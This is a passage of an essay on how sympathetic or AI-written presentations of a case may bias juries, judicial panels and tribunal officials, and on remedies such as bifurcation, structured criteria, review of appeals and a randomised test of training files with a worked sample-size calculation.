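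Suppose 60% of individual jurors would convict after a plain presentation of a close case, and 48% after a sympathetic one. Suppose also that twelve jurors vote independently on the first ballot, that the majority on that ballot prevails 90% of the time, and that tied juries are equally likely to convict or acquit. About 70% of juries would then convict after the plain presentation and 46% after the sympathetic one, so deliberation would roughly double the gap, from 12 percentage points to 24.

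In a clear case, the same process of deliberation would almost eliminate the gap between the two presentations. If 92% of individuals would convict after the plain presentation and 80% after the sympathetic one, nearly every jury would start with a majority for conviction after either one. Deliberation may therefore correct for sympathetic presentation better in clear cases than in close ones, where the correction is needed more.

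The choice of jurors also matters. The 2022 review cites a study by De La Fuente and colleagues in which juries whose members already leaned towards the same side moved further in that direction when the evidence was ambiguous. Mixed juries seem to discuss cases more carefully. *What do other people think he deserves?* (2023) summarises an experiment by Sommers in which six-person mock juries with two Black members discussed more facts and made fewer errors than all-white juries. Bergold and Kovera, writing for SPSP, a society of psychologists, also found that more diverse mock juries had better discussions.

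*Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) recommends larger juries and unanimous verdicts. Unanimity lets one juror who is unmoved by a story hold out against eleven who are moved by it, though in practice most holdouts give way. None of this research measured whether diversity or unanimity makes a jury less responsive to a sympathetic party.

### Panels in place of single officials

Panels can also enlarge a bias that their members share. In the forged-visa experiment, judges ruled against the sick girl's father 44% of the time and against the cartel's man 60% of the time. If three such judges voted independently and the majority decided, the panel would rule against the father 41% of the time and the cartel's man 65%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 24.

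Panels are better at protecting people from an unusual judge. An asylum seeker whose judge grants only 5% of claims would have a much better chance if two colleagues with more typical grant rates could outvote that judge.

Judges on real panels also influence one another. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of sex discrimination cases in the federal appeal courts. Women who sued won more often when one of the three judges was a woman, even though the two men could have outvoted her. This suggests that a colleague with a different view can change judges' minds, but it isn't evidence that discussion reduces sympathy. A tribunal should probably choose panel members with different backgrounds and reserve panels for close cases, since each panel needs three judges instead of one.

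### Separate decisions and structured criteria

Courts often decide guilt first and the penalty later. This order protects the decision on guilt only if the decision-maker does not yet know the facts that matter to the penalty. The federal judges in the forged-visa experiment, for example, already knew about the sick daughter when they ruled on the forgery.

The 2022 review describes a method forensic laboratories can use for a similar problem. An examiner first records what a fingerprint from the crime scene shows and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner must document any later change to the first analysis. Ruth's judge could likewise record a finding on the rent before reading about her son, and explain any later change.

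None of these studies tested this method on judges. Engel and colleagues give one reason to think separation may sometimes be unnecessary. German prosecutors routinely read out a defendant's criminal record during the trial, which American courts generally forbid. But in the American experiments, hearing about a previous conviction did not make participants significantly more likely to convict. This is only indirect evidence about sympathy, because a criminal record is more likely to provoke hostility.

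Structured criteria, such as sentencing guidelines, list what the decision-maker should consider and sometimes how much it should count, but judges who use them still decide differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that American federal judges vary widely in their sentences despite highly structured guidelines. Disability judges follow five set questions, yet GAO found a gap of 46 points between strict and generous ones. These differences need not come from sympathy, but they are large enough that sympathy could play a substantial part.

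Criteria can still limit the damage. In *Horcasitas*, the legal range for manslaughter capped what the avatar could add to the sentence. Criteria can also replace an overall impression with something a reviewer can check. For example, "Did the tenant produce a receipt or bank record?" leaves less room for sympathy than "Was the tenant believable?" But requiring a receipt would be unfair to an honest tenant whose landlord never gave one.

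### Written reasons and training

Written reasons are a weak safeguard on their own. The judges in the war-crimes appeal had to explain their decisions, and none mentioned the defendant's character, although it appeared to sway them. No group of judges decided the case without giving reasons, so the effect might have been larger without that requirement.

Beyond a general explanation, a tribunal could require the official to cite specific evidence for each disputed finding and address the best evidence against it. An official who had relied on a feeling might struggle to do this, or might simply find a citation that fits. The requirement is worth testing, especially because a reviewer can check the citations.

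*Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) lists training, testing and auditing among the possible remedies for judges' biases, but there is little evidence that training reduces the effect of sympathy. Experienced judges did no better than new ones in the forged-visa experiment. In Bailey's study, reading about trauma did not noticeably change how credible laypeople found an asylum seeker. Lynch and Shaw question how much education about bias can achieve if people keep making decisions under the same conditions.

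The results of an experiment on their own tribunal might persuade judges more than a lecture would, because they could no longer assume that the problem affects only other people.

### Why appeal catches so little

John Poole was 18 when a Michigan court sentenced him to life in prison without parole. At his trial, jurors had heard an inadmissible statement by his uncle implicating him, and his lawyer had not objected. Sandberg and colleagues report that Poole later argued that his lawyer had failed him. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

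This can make it hard for defendants to win an appeal, whether or not their lawyer objected at trial. If the lawyer objected and the judge gave an instruction, appeal courts usually assume that the jury followed it. If the lawyer stayed silent, a court may decide that silence was sensible because an instruction might have backfired.

Staying silent at trial also makes an appeal harder to win, because courts generally apply a stricter test to errors that nobody raised at the time. In Illinois, an appeal court can still consider such an error if the evidence was "closely balanced". This exception is reasonable because sympathy probably matters most in close cases, but the appeal judges have to assess the balance from a written record.

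Horcasitas won his appeal even though his lawyer had not objected. The appeal judges could watch the video, and the trial judge had praised it. Sympathy usually leaves much less evidence. If an official believes a claimant because her AI-written account moved him, but writes that the account was "detailed and consistent", an appeal judge will see an ordinary finding of fact and will usually defer to it.

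More appeals would mainly catch decisions that were too harsh, because American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal and disability claimants don't appeal when they win. To catch decisions that were too generous as well, an agency has to review a random sample of successful claims.

A lawyer who suspects that a presentation is unfair should object early, ask the judge to explain how much weight they will give it, and make sure the recording goes into the case file, so that the appeal court has something to examine.

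### A randomised test for a tribunal

A tribunal can test whether sympathetic presentation affects its decisions by running an experiment on its own officials. It would write a plain and a sympathetic version of each training file and give each official one of the two at random. If officials grant the sympathetic versions more often, the presentation has changed their decisions.

Both versions must contain the same relevant facts. In a disability file, the plain version might state that the claimant can sit for 20 minutes and stood throughout a school concert. The sympathetic version could describe her leaning against the back wall while her daughter looked for her in the audience. If only the sympathetic version mentioned the concert, it would contain extra evidence about her back, and a higher grant rate might be correct. Lawyers who don't know the purpose of the test could list the relevant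 facts in each version to check that they match.

The files should be close cases that officials would grant about half the time. Suppose officials grant a share p₁ of the plain files and p₂ of the sympathetic ones. The number of decisions needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 50% to 55%,

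n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

For a rise from 50% to 60%, n is about 385. Halving the difference a tribunal wants to detect therefore roughly quadruples the sample it needs.

A large agency could run the bigger test. The 1,251 disability judges who closed cases in 2023 could produce the 3,120 decisions needed if each decided three files. A tribunal with 40 members could have each member decide 20 files, half in each version, which would give 400 decisions per version. No member should see both versions of the same file. The formula treats the decisions as independent, but each member decides several files and each file goes to several members, so a statistician should adjust for this.

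The smaller test would miss a real five-point effect about 70% of the time. A tribunal that finds no significant difference should therefore report the range of effects it could not rule out, rather than claim that sympathy does not affect its members' decisions.

The same method can isolate the effect of AI. A tribunal could compare a claimant's own statement with a chatbot's version of the same facts, or a transcript with a synthetic voice reading it. It could also test a remedy, such as asking officials to record the facts before they read about hardship. Testing a remedy takes far more decisions. To show that a remedy cuts a ten-point gap to five, a tribunal would need about 12,400 decisions across the four combinations of file and procedure, so several tribunals would probably have to pool their results.

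### Why the test needs training files

Running this experiment on live cases would be unfair. If a tribunal randomly removed the emotional passages from a real claimant's statement, she might lose a benefit she needs, and the official might never see material she has a legal right to submit. Adding a sympathetic story to a real file would be just as unfair to her opponent.

Live cases also make a poor experiment because claimants who use AI may differ from those who don't, and each claim normally gets only one decision. Dozens of officials can decide the same claim from a training file without affecting anyone's rights.

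The drawback is that officials may behave differently when nothing is at stake. They might read more carefully because they know somebody is checking, or less carefully because no claimant will suffer. The tribunal could tell them in advance that some training files will measure consistency, without revealing which features vary. It should explain the purpose afterwards.

The tribunal should report results for the whole group rather than rank its members. If an official decides ten files in each version, the measured difference between versions has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points either way, which is too wide to judge one person by. Rachlinski and Wistrich also conclude that judges overreact to appeals, promotion and other forms of accountability. An official who feared a bad score might reject deserving claimants who wrote well.

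### Warning signs in live cases

One warning sign in live cases is a grant rate that rises along with AI-assisted filing while the facts of the cases stay the same. Suppose the share of claims that use AI rises from 20% to 60%, and the overall grant rate from 50% to 54%. If AI caused the whole increase, it raised the chance of success for claims that used it by ten percentage points on average, because 0.40 × 10 = 4.

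To tell whether the facts have changed, the tribunal should compare the evidence in the files, such as diagnoses, test results and bank records, as well as the claimants' accounts. More claimants may be winning because AI helped them find missing records. New officials or policies can also change grant rates, as they probably did in the American immigration courts. If none of these explains the rise, the tribunal could take a random sample of finished cases, remove the claimants' narratives but keep the relevant facts, and ask other officials how they would decide.

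The grant rate can stay steady while decisions become less fair. If officials feel they should grant about half of all claims, a moving AI-written account could succeed in place of an equally strong but clumsily written one. The tribunal should therefore also check whether similar claims prepared without AI have started to fail more often.

Another warning sign is a decision that cites character where the law requires facts. "She is a devoted mother" does not explain why a judge found that the rent was paid, and "he would never lie" should not replace comparing an asylum seeker's account with other evidence. Reviewers should also look for contempt, since calling a claimant "demanding" may be just as irrelevant.

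Reviewers could search thousands of decisions for such phrases, but they would have to read each phrase in context, because a parent's devotion can be relevant to hardship. Officials who know about the search may also stop using the phrases without deciding any differently, as laypeople seem to have done when told to ignore an asylum seeker's demeanour. If the phrases become less common after a warning, a tribunal should repeat the randomised test before concluding that its decisions have improved.
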